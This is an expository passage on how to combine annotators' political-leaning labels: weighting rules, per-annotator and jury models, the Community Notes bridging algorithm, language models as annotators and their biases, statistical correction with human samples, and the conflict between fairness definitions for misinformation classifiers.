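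Some statistical methods instead estimate how reliable each annotator is and give less weight to those whose labels often differ from the estimated true answer. These methods are useful against careless workers. But in a pool that is 56% left-leaning, a careful conservative annotator with a consistent view can look unreliable.

A team can report how close the result was under any rule. In the worked example, if the centre and right split the remaining weight equally, the label becomes right-leaning once the left has about 47% of the total. A reader who would give the left more or less weight than that can see what the label would be.

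### Training on the split itself

A team can also train a classifier to predict the distribution of answers. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy,

loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ,

where qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and pₖ is the probability the model gives it. If 45% of annotators called a post right-leaning, a model that outputs 45% has a loss of 0.69, and one that outputs 5% has a loss of 1.38. Training on the single label "not right-leaning" would instead push the output towards zero and teach the model to be confident about a post that divided its readers.

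This method needs many answers per text, since three annotators can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. It also records how many people disagreed but not who they were. Someone still has to choose whether the classifier should learn a share of 52.8% or 45%.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues preserve more information by modelling each annotator. In their main design, a shared BERT network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a separate small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. During training, the loss includes only the labels that people gave. For a new text, the model predicts every annotator's label, and the team can combine the predictions by majority vote or any other rule.

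They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, against 57.3 for a BERT model trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 50 to 59, while recall fell from 69 to 60. Training took 22 minutes, compared with about 20 for the BERT model. On a second dataset, covering six emotions, the new model did better on only two. After the researchers excluded annotators with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it did better on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

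The clearer benefit was knowing when the model was likely to be wrong. The researchers measured uncertainty by multiplying the predicted shares of "yes" and "no" answers, which gives at most 0.25. On the Gab posts, uncertainty averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. The 45–55 split in the worked example would score 0.248, so a team could send such posts to a person.

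Many political datasets have too few labels per annotator for this design. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, whereas the workers in the Reddit study judged 18 difficult pairs. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. Its models outperformed both majority-vote training and individual annotator models on several subjective tasks. Grouping by agreement also avoids assuming that people divide by party. A team would still need enough items labelled by several annotators to tell who agrees with whom.

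### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a classifier choose whose predicted answers count. That person specifies the makeup of a 12-member jury, such as four liberals, four conservatives and four independents. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new text and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this process 100 times and uses the median jury's result as the verdict. It can also report how many juries disagreed.

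The researchers trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for a comment regardless of who is judging it, was off by 0.90. A version given people's groups, including their politics, race and gender, but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement, which is a good reason not to treat "the conservative view" of a text as a single thing.

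Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which the original annotators had disagreed more than usual. The juries used a different model as well as different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. It also gives little evidence about political balance, because the moderators added many more non-white and non-binary jurors but didn't significantly change the shares of liberals and conservatives.

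The system can search for the smallest change to a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict, with the size of a change measured as the sum of squared changes in seats. Suppose the jury in the worked example has four seats per group, and jurors answer at their groups' average rates. The result is 45%. Giving the left two more seats, one from the centre and one from the right, raises it to 51% and reverses the label. Someone who thinks their post was mislabelled could use this to argue about the jury's composition.

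One person can choose the whole simulated jury, whereas lawyers for both sides help select the jury in an American court. The simulated jurors are predictions, so they don't deliberate as real jurors do. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could pack a jury or use it to avoid blame for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and holding the organisation responsible for the result.

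### How Community Notes finds agreement across camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), doesn't ask people about their politics. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. In the pilot, notes with enough helpful votes appeared under posts. Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain that this left the system open to partisan voting, since contributors tended to rate notes by people on their own side as helpful. In February 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with different rating habits rate as helpful.

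Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, an account by the Twitter staff who built it, give the formula. The predicted rating of note n by user u is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how lenient the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are positions on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating when the user and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

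The algorithm starts without knowing any of these values. It searches for the ones that minimise

Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λᵢ(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + λ_f(fᵤ² + fₙ²),

with the sum covering every rating that users actually gave. The second and third parts are penalties for large values. Because λᵢ is 0.15 and λ_f only 0.03, it is cheaper to explain a rating by the user's position than by the note's helpfulness. A note therefore gets a high iₙ only if people at different points on the line rate it as helpful. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if iₙ was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful at −0.08 or below.

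Suppose μ is 0.2, and ignore leniency and the penalties. Ninety users at −1 rate a note as helpful, and ten users at +1 rate it as unhelpful. The pilot's rule required 84% helpful votes, so the note would have appeared. The new formula fits these ratings exactly with fₙ = −0.5 and iₙ = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. If 80% of users on each side rate another note as helpful, fₙ is zero and iₙ is 0.6. That note appears, although it would have failed under the old rule.

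A team could apply the same idea to political labels. If the algorithm placed the left, centre and right annotators from the worked example at −1, 0 and +1, the best straight line through their answers would give 46% at the midpoint. That is close to the 45% from equal weights, and the team would not have to ask annotators about their politics. But it would need annotators who label many of the same texts. Community Notes, for example, ignored users with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.

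The algorithm also has a less balanced step. After a first run, it removes users whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, then runs again. This and a similar check on note writers removed about half of the users and ratings. The filtering may keep out careless raters, but it can also exclude people who honestly disagree with the consensus.

### Testing the bridging algorithm

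Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets, some with notes and some without. Notes chosen by bridging algorithms made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Twitter used that survey to select its algorithm, so the selected algorithm's result may be inflated. In a later survey evaluating that algorithm, the reduction was 26%. Bridging raised the notes' helpfulness ratings by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful in the later survey.

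*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people active in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total but followed camp lines less closely. The new rule also gave fewer notes a definite status.

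The evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten outside evaluators judged 160 of them, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The article's discussion nevertheless associates the switch with more helpful notes. The comparison is observational, and the number of contributors grew over the same period, so the algorithm may not have caused all the changes.

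In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether a single line is enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and giving each user and note a position on two axes. The first axis matched left and right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second axis improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added little.

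They then looked at notes that had many ratings but barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second axis and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. The two-axis model also gave them low helpfulness scores, so adding an axis wouldn't be enough to get them published. But the finding matters for anyone who balances a panel by left and right, because two conservatives can disagree about a health story for reasons the panel's design doesn't capture.

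### Truth, weights and the final decision

Agreement across camps is not evidence that a statement is true. If one camp firmly believes a false claim, its members may reject an accurate correction, and if both camps believe it, they may approve a false note. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the algorithm might fail to find good notes on the most contentious subjects and, at the extreme, might work well only on trivial ones.

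Recent results are consistent with that worry. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the ratings company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterm elections had no public note. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) supports Community Notes and has built an AI note-writer for it, but warns that consensus has limits. DiResta describes the belief that elections are rigged, and that fact-checkers lie about it, as "MAGA catechism". An accurate note on that subject seems unlikely to persuade both camps.

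A post may also lack a note because nobody wrote one or too few people rated it, so a missing note doesn't prove that the consensus rule blocked it. Researchers can investigate this on X because the code and ratings are public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), for example, recalculated notes' scores with the platform's own code. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that Instagram's version covered only 3% of the false posts debunked by one fact-checking site. Outsiders are much less able to find out why. A submission published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, notes that Meta had released neither its algorithm nor its ratings.

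The objection about truth is weaker for labels of political leaning. A claim about vote counts can be correct whatever people think of it, but "right-leaning" partly describes how people divide up politics, so agreement between opponents is decent evidence that the label fits. However, requiring both sides to agree will leave many abusive posts unlabelled if each side refuses to accept them as its own.

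Every set of weights is political, and bridging gives each camp something close to a veto. A team can't avoid choosing a rule by keeping the full distribution or handing the matter to an algorithm. But it can choose the rule before seeing the results, publish it and report how many labels would change under another one. The choice hardly matters if 2% would change, but at 20% the rule is part of the definition of "right-leaning".

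A platform eventually has to turn the annotators' answers into a decision, such as whether to show an advertisement. The best reason to store every answer is that different decisions can use different rules. A researcher estimating a newspaper's average slant can use the percentages directly, while a platform that removes posts might require a majority in every group of annotators. The platform can label borderline cases "contested" and send them to a human reviewer. That is safer than pretending the annotators agreed, but it isn't neutral, since a campaign whose advertisement spends four days in review before an election can't run it during that time.

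## Using a language model as the annotator

Every rule for combining annotators' answers requires several people to read each text, so many teams now get their labels from a large language model instead. They define each category in a prompt, add an article, and record the model's label. They then compare a sample of these labels with human ones. If the two match well enough, they run the model on the whole collection and either analyse its labels directly or use them to train a smaller classifier.

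Annotation by language model has spread because it needs no training data and can label thousands of articles a day. *Large Language Model Hacking* reviewed 93 studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as annotators or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 left out checking the model's labels against human labels.

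### Writing the prompt

The prompt has to carry the whole definition, and small changes to it can alter the labels. For *The explanation makes sense*, researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the articles that Baly and colleagues had collected. They compared four prompts at the same settings:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short definitions of left, center and right | 62% |
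| Similar definitions, reworded | 57% |
| Definitions, typical positions of each side and a list of outlets | 59% |
| Definitions and a list of outlets | 68% |

The first two prompts differ mainly in style. The second tells the model it is a political expert and rewords the definitions, and accuracy falls by five points. The long list of typical positions doesn't help either, perhaps because the model stuck too closely to it.

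The 68% is the best result but also the most suspect, because the prompt states which outlets are left, center or right, and nearly all these articles have the same label as their outlet. The researchers withheld each article's source, but the model could still recognize the outlet from the text and copy its label from the list. The researchers doubted that this was a good way to classify articles.

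As with any other classifier, a team should choose its prompt on a validation set and keep the test set for the final score.

### The Media Bias Detector

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a full system of this kind, led from the University of Pennsylvania. Five times a day, the system records the homepages of major news publishers. It covered ten publishers at its launch in June 2024 and has covered 21 since May 2025. It picks out the most prominent articles, strips advertisements and most mentions of the publisher, and sends the text to GPT-4o. The model writes a short analysis of the article's politics, then scores the article on an 11-point scale between the two American parties. The researchers collected more than 150,000 articles from 2024.

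They define an article's lean as how far it aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of Republicans or Democrats, which is broad because it includes "concerns". GPT-4o tends to score articles that support social justice movements as leaning Democratic, even if they neither endorse nor criticise a party. It might also give that score to a plain report on a subject that mostly worries Democrats. However, the system doesn't call any article biased, and is meant for comparing publishers or following one publisher over time. This restriction is sensible because a definition that is slightly off for every publisher affects comparisons less than it affects judgments of single articles.

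The researchers checked the subject labels regularly. Annotators reviewed about 150 articles a day and accepted 86.5% of the topics in June 2025. For political lean there was a single exercise with 50 articles and three PhD students in communication. On average, the students responded to GPT-4o's analysis as follows:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Agree | 73% |
| Somewhat agree | 13% |
| Neither | 3% |
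| Somewhat disagree | 6% |
| Disagree | 5% |

These figures are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary news. The researchers drew ten articles from each of five bands of the scale, so only ten came from the middle band and 20 from the two extremes. One student also said that some articles with nothing to do with politics had received a lean. Such articles are probably much more common on a homepage than in this sample.

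The students also saw GPT-4o's analysis before giving their own view. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull people towards the model's answer. They defend the design by arguing that several labels can be reasonable for one article, and that a visitor to their website only needs to find the label reasonable. This is fair enough as a test of the website, but a developer deciding whether the model could replace human annotators needs to know what those annotators would have chosen without seeing its analysis.

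### Showing annotators the model's answer

*The explanation makes sense* gives some idea of how strong that pull can be. In an experiment, 124 American crowd workers each classified three news snippets, averaging about 77 words, and rated their confidence. The workers then saw a label generated by GPT-4o, with either a one-sentence explanation or three bullet points, and classified the same snippet again.

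Workers changed 14 of 186 labels (7.5%) after a brief explanation and 37 of 186 (20%) after a detailed one. Among those who initially disagreed with the model, 10 of 68 switched to its label after a brief explanation and 32 of 76 after a detailed one. Average confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, by almost the same amount whether or not the model's label matched the outlet's rating.

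The workers also agreed with each other more after seeing the model's answers, with average alpha rising from 0.18 to 0.28. But the share of their labels that matched the outlets' ratings stayed at 47%, so a team that looked only at alpha would conclude that its labels had improved when they matched the ratings no more often. The workers' match rate rose from 68% to 76% when the model's answer matched the rating and fell from 26% to 18% when it didn't.

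Only 51 labels changed, so the estimates are rough. Because every worker saw a label with the explanation, the experiment can't isolate the explanation's effect. For 8 of the 60 snippets, the brief and detailed explanations came with different labels, but the result held when the researchers excluded those snippets.

The 73% for the Media Bias Detector is best read as the share of analyses that informed readers accepted, even though PhD students who follow politics may be harder to sway than crowd workers reading short extracts. A team can measure independent agreement by having annotators record their own label before they see the model's answer. If annotators may change their label afterwards, the team should keep both versions.

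### Where model and human labels differ

Two sets of labels can also match on most articles while depending on different things in the text. Chatterjee (2026) tested this in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* with 9,830 AllSides articles, using the AllSides labels as the human standard. Chatterjee compared them with labels from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A third set came from GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning (further training) on examples with AllSides labels.

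Llama also scored how positively each article treated the people and ideas in it. Chatterjee grouped these scores by topic and estimated how much the label changes when the tone towards one topic changes. An article about Donald Trump may be more likely to come from the right whatever its tone, so Chatterjee first used the topics to predict both the tone and the label. The method, called double machine learning, then relates the part of the tone that the topics don't predict to the part of the label they don't predict.

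The table shows how far the label shifts, with left as 0, center as 1 and right as 2, when coverage of Trump goes from fairly negative to fairly positive (from the 25th to the 75th percentile):

| Source of labels | Macro-F1 against AllSides | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides | – | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 72 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 0.316 |

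Tone had roughly two to three times as much weight in the unadapted models' labels as in the AllSides labels, on this topic and several others. It usually moved both sets of labels in the same direction, with friendlier coverage of Trump or the Republican Party moving them to the right and friendlier coverage of Barack Obama or the Democratic Party moving them to the left. But a researcher who used Llama's labels would greatly overestimate how much tone matters. F1 scores did not reveal this problem, since Llama scored higher than the unadapted GPT-4o-mini but exaggerated the effect of tone more.

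The human labels may explain part of the gap. Most of the AllSides labels probably just repeat the outlet's rating, although Chatterjee treats them as expert judgements of each article. An outlet's rating stays the same whether a particular story about Trump is friendly or hostile, so tone would have a weak effect on these labels even if every expert reader paid close attention to it. Fine-tuning could then bring a model closer to AllSides by teaching it to recognise outlets. The prompt also did not define left, center or right, and Llama's labels and sentiment scores may share the same mistakes. The test is worth repeating with labels from people who read the articles without knowing the publisher.

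Party names are another cue that models use. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's party-name experiment on language models. Unlike the human coders, the models changed their labels even for mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties. Masking party names may therefore matter more for models than for human coders. Its effect is also easier to test with a model, because a team can run every text with and without the name and count how many labels change.

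A model's accuracy can also vary with the outlet. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs and the Fact-Checking Methodology of Human Experts*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) used models to profile whole outlets. Their error analysis showed that the models did better on popular outlets and American ones. Training data presumably contains less text about a regional paper in Kenya than about CNN. A validation sample of famous American outlets would hide this weakness.

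All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably match human labels more often. But a low score on AllSides data doesn't by itself show that a model classifies articles poorly, because the labels describe outlets and even a perfect article classifier would do badly against them.

### What the base model brings with it

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone gives them a labelling task, and that text has political leanings. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced how those leanings affect finished classifiers. They took four copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and trained each further on a different collection: left-wing news, right-wing news, left-wing Reddit forums or right-wing Reddit forums. They removed text that seemed hateful and kept the collections about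 the same size. They then trained each copy on identical labelled data to detect hate speech or misinformation, so any difference between the detectors had to come from the earlier training text.

Overall hate-speech scores barely differed across the four partisan versions, with F1 ranging from 80.2 to 81.8 on one of the two datasets. For misinformation the range was wider, from 85.1 to 88.2, with the right-wing Reddit version lowest. The differences between groups of texts were larger, and the overall hate-speech scores don't show them. The left-leaning versions were better at catching hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones did better when the targets were white people or men. Each side's detectors were also stricter with misinformation from the other side's media.

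RoBERTa dates from 2019, and few annotation projects would choose it today. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, looked for similar effects in eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, which Google and Alibaba released in 2025. They prompted the models, without retraining them, to take on political roles such as a libertarian right-winger or an authoritarian left-winger. The roles greatly changed the models' answers to a political questionnaire. On the economic scale, which runs from −10 to +10, one Gemma model moved from −2.7 to +6.9 in a free-market role and to −7.4 as a Marxist.

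The same kind of instruction had only a modest effect on hate-speech detection, comparable to rewording the prompt in other ways. The target of the hate speech had a larger effect. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 for texts targeting LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for texts targeting women. In a small test where the models labelled the sentiment towards 30 debate topics, left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles each lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, while a centrist role lowered it by about three.

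This is weaker evidence against the 2023 finding than it may seem. A role prompt is a short instruction, whereas Feng and colleagues changed what the model had learned. Debevc and colleagues also measured how roles affected hate-speech scores for all target groups combined. If a role made a model stricter about insults to Muslims and more lenient about insults to Christians, the two changes could largely cancel out in that measure. The main result from 2023 was that overall scores can stay level while results for individual groups differ.

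Choosing a model that looks politically neutral is not an easy solution either. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the questionnaire because its answers had little to do with the questions. They pointed in a left-libertarian direction on 50% of the items, exactly the rate expected by chance. A team that picked its annotator by this score would get a model that could barely annotate.

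### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Researchers usually want labels to test a hypothesis, such as that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often a model's labels lead to the wrong conclusion. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including several on political ideology, and 2,361 hypotheses that someone might test with them. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels using various prompts, tested each hypothesis with human labels and with the models' labels, and compared the conclusions. "Hacking" refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

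| Source of labels | Finds a difference where human labels show none | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than labelling at random. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and for some models the risk on ideology tasks exceeded 65%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average. Chatterjee's result for Trump coverage is the same kind of error.

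The risk is much greater if someone wants a particular result. With just these models and five to seven prompts per task, the researchers could produce a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. They could also hide 98% of the real differences and reverse 68% of them. With only the seven best models, they could still produce about 70% of the false findings and hide 68% of the real ones. This would be hard to detect because the finished paper would show only one well-known model and one reasonable prompt.

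Some of the accidental errors would probably also occur with a second team of human annotators. The study counts a conclusion as wrong if it is statistically significant with one set of labels but not the other, and small labelling differences can change results close to the significance threshold. Error rates were highest there, approaching 70%, but remained substantial further away. However, the figures may be too low for political labelling, because the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and vague political articles are the kind of text this would exclude. Removing these texts also weakens the evidence for their finding that human agreement didn't predict the risk, since little disagreement was left in the data.

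Better prompts offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. The study's statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation, and less than 1% of that explained portion came from whether a prompt was detailed or included examples. High accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions either. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 93 out of 100 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

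The researchers recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested. For a study of press slant, I would also plan from the start to use several models, because a result that holds for only one of them mostly reflects that model.

### Correcting the results with human labels

A team can estimate how far the model's errors have shifted a result by having people label a random sample. Suppose the team wants the average leaning of 10,000 articles, scored as 0 for left, 0.5 for centre and 1 for right. The model's labels average 0.44. People label 400 of the articles, drawn at random. On those 400, the model's labels average 0.45 and the people's average 0.53, so the model's average is 0.08 too far to the left by the people's standard. Adding 0.08 to 0.44 gives a corrected average of 0.52 for all 10,000 articles.

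The corrected average is usually more precise than the average of the 400 human labels alone. If the human labels have a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard error of their average is 0.021. If the differences between human and model labels have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of the corrected average is about 0.015, which is nearly as good as doubling the number of human labels. If the model's labels were unrelated to the human ones, this simple estimate would be less precise than using the human labels alone.

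The sample needn't give every article the same chance of selection, as long as the team knows the chances. The general formula is

corrected average = (1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)],

where N is the number of articles, mᵢ is the model's label for article i and yᵢ the human one. Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the article and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the article had of being chosen. An article with a 10% chance therefore counts ten times, standing in for nine similar ones that nobody read.

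Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a version that needs fewer human labels. It uses the labels collected so far to predict which articles' labels will be hardest to guess, and sends more of those articles to people. It also estimates how much weight to give the models' answers. The resulting interval stays valid however often the team checks it, so the team can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. In simulations, sending people the texts on which the models disagreed worked markedly worse than choosing texts at random, although many teams would probably think of that approach first.

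They tried the method on 8,296 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, using three inexpensive models from 2026: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The method needed 483 human labels to estimate the average leaning with an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 566 for the best rival method. For an interval 0.06 wide, it needed 1,032, compared with 1,342.

Being able to stop at any time means the team needs more human labels. If the team fixes the sample size beforehand, a plain random sample of 385 human labels gives a conventional 95% interval no wider than 0.10 for any average between 0 and 1, without any model. The true average in this collection was 0.52, slightly right of centre. An interval 0.06 wide around that figure would run from 0.49 to 0.55, so more than a thousand human labels still wouldn't show which way the collection leans.

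Corrections can also make a study miss real differences. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that two existing correction methods reduced false findings to the expected level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false findings to about 10%. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid reporting a difference that doesn't exist may be better off with a small human sample than with a huge set of model labels.

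None of these methods corrects the human labels. Gao and colleagues assume those labels contain no errors. The "human labels" in their example are AllSides' ratings, so the method estimates AllSides' average rating of the collection. Suppose a second panel with different politics labels the same 400 articles in the worked example and averages 0.47. The correction becomes 0.02 and the result 0.46. The formula works as intended with both panels, but the collection leans slightly right according to the first and slightly left according to the second.

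The random sample is therefore the best place to spend money on a politically balanced panel. If left- and right-leaning annotators each label all 400 articles, the team can run the correction once with each group's labels and publish both results. A finding that holds with both sets of labels is much easier to defend than one that depends on which group did the labeling.

The correction also applies only to the average, so each article keeps the label the model gave it. This is fine for a study of the press, but it doesn't help a campaign whose advertisement a platform has wrongly marked as political.

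## Testing whether errors fall equally on left and right

A classifier with a good overall score can still make most of its mistakes on one side. A filter for political advertisements might catch both parties' campaigns equally well, yet wrongly block many advertisements from environmental charities and hardly any from gun clubs. To find such a difference, an auditor has to decide what would count as equal errors, then compare the errors on left- and right-leaning texts. Most published audits concern misinformation and abuse, probably because accusations of political bias are most common there, but the same measures work for filters that detect political content.

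### Three definitions of equal treatment

Take a classifier that flags news articles as false. Independence means that it flags the same share of each side's articles:

P(flagged | left) = P(flagged | right).

Separation means that its error rates are the same. It wrongly flags the same share of each side's accurate articles and misses the same share of each side's false ones:

P(flagged | left, accurate) = P(flagged | right, accurate)

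P(not flagged | left, false) = P(not flagged | right, false).

Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct on either side:

P(false | flagged, left) = P(false | flagged, right).

The writer of an accurate article has the most reason to care about separation, which keeps the risk of being wrongly flagged from depending on politics. A reader who sees a warning label will care more about precision. Independence is the easiest to check because nobody has to judge which articles are false.

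The conflict between these definitions became well known through COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

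### Why the definitions conflict

For *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023), trained coders labeled articles about American politics from ten days in February 2018. They judged 78 of 395 liberal articles (20%) and 112 of 311 conservative articles (36%) to be false or partly false. These base rates apply only to the sample, because the researchers drew equal numbers of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets on each side.

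A perfect classifier would flag exactly those articles. It would satisfy separation because it would make no errors, and its precision would be 100% for both sides. But it would pass 64% of conservative articles and 80.3% of liberal ones, so it would fail independence by 16 percentage points. The ratio of those pass rates is 0.797, so it would also fail a rule of thumb from American discrimination law, under which a process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the other's.

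Real classifiers make errors, and then separation and equal precision conflict too. Chouldechova derives an equation that holds for each group separately:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall,

where p is the base rate. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Park and colleagues' sample, p/(1 − p) is 0.25 for liberal articles and 0.56 for conservative ones. The accurate conservative articles would therefore face more than twice the risk of a wrongful flag.

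The table shows three imaginary classifiers applied to these articles. Each catches 60% of the false articles on each side, and each satisfies a different definition. The first figure in each cell is for liberal articles and the second for conservative ones.

| Definition satisfied | Articles flagged | Accurate articles wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 22% / 22% | 13% / 1% | 54% / 98% |
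| Separation | 18% / 27% | 8% / 8% | 65% / 81% |
| Equal precision | 16% / 29% | 5% / 11% | 75% / 75% |

A liberal could fairly complain about the first classifier and a conservative about the last. Both could object to the second, because it flags more conservative articles but is wrong more often when it flags a liberal one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that give each item a probability instead of a yes or no. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier predicts perfectly. The first is that among each side's articles that get a score of, for example, 30%, about 30% are false. The second is that false articles have the same average score on both sides, and the third is that accurate articles do too.

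The reason takes only a little algebra. Let y be the average score of false articles and x the average score of accurate ones. If the scores are right on average, the mean score for each side must equal its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If false articles average a score of 0.6 on both sides, accurate ones must average 0.10 on the liberal side and 0.23 on the conservative side. Both averages can match across the two sides only if prediction is perfect, with every false article scoring 1 and every accurate one scoring 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human moderators as well as software.

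When base rates differ, independence and separation can both hold only if the classifier flags accurate and false articles at the same rate, as it would if it never flagged anything or flagged at random.

For most decisions about individual texts, separation seems the best starting point, because a writer's political side shouldn't raise the risk of being wrongly flagged. Independence makes more sense when nobody trusts the available labels for what counts as false, but it is a reasonable standard of fairness only if the two sides break the rule equally often.

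### A classifier that passed one test and failed another

Park and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of their articles and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used features such as the number of question marks, emotional language and words for political identities. It classified 81.5% of liberal articles correctly but only 65.9% of conservative ones, and the researchers concluded that it was biased.

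The classifier looked almost perfectly fair by another measure, disparate impact, which is the share of conservative articles it passed as credible divided by the same share for liberal articles. It scored 1.03, where 1 is ideal. It passed a slightly larger share of conservative articles than liberal ones, although the coders had found more false articles among the conservative ones.

Both results make sense if the classifier hardly flagged anything. A program that called every article true would correctly label 80.3% of the liberal articles and 64.0% of the conservative ones, close to the actual figures. Its disparate impact would be 1, and it would satisfy separation because it would miss every false article on both sides. Most of the accuracy gap therefore comes from the base rates. The paper gives 58.9% as the score for always choosing the most common label, but by its own counts that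 score would be 73%, only slightly below the classifier's overall accuracy of 74.5%.

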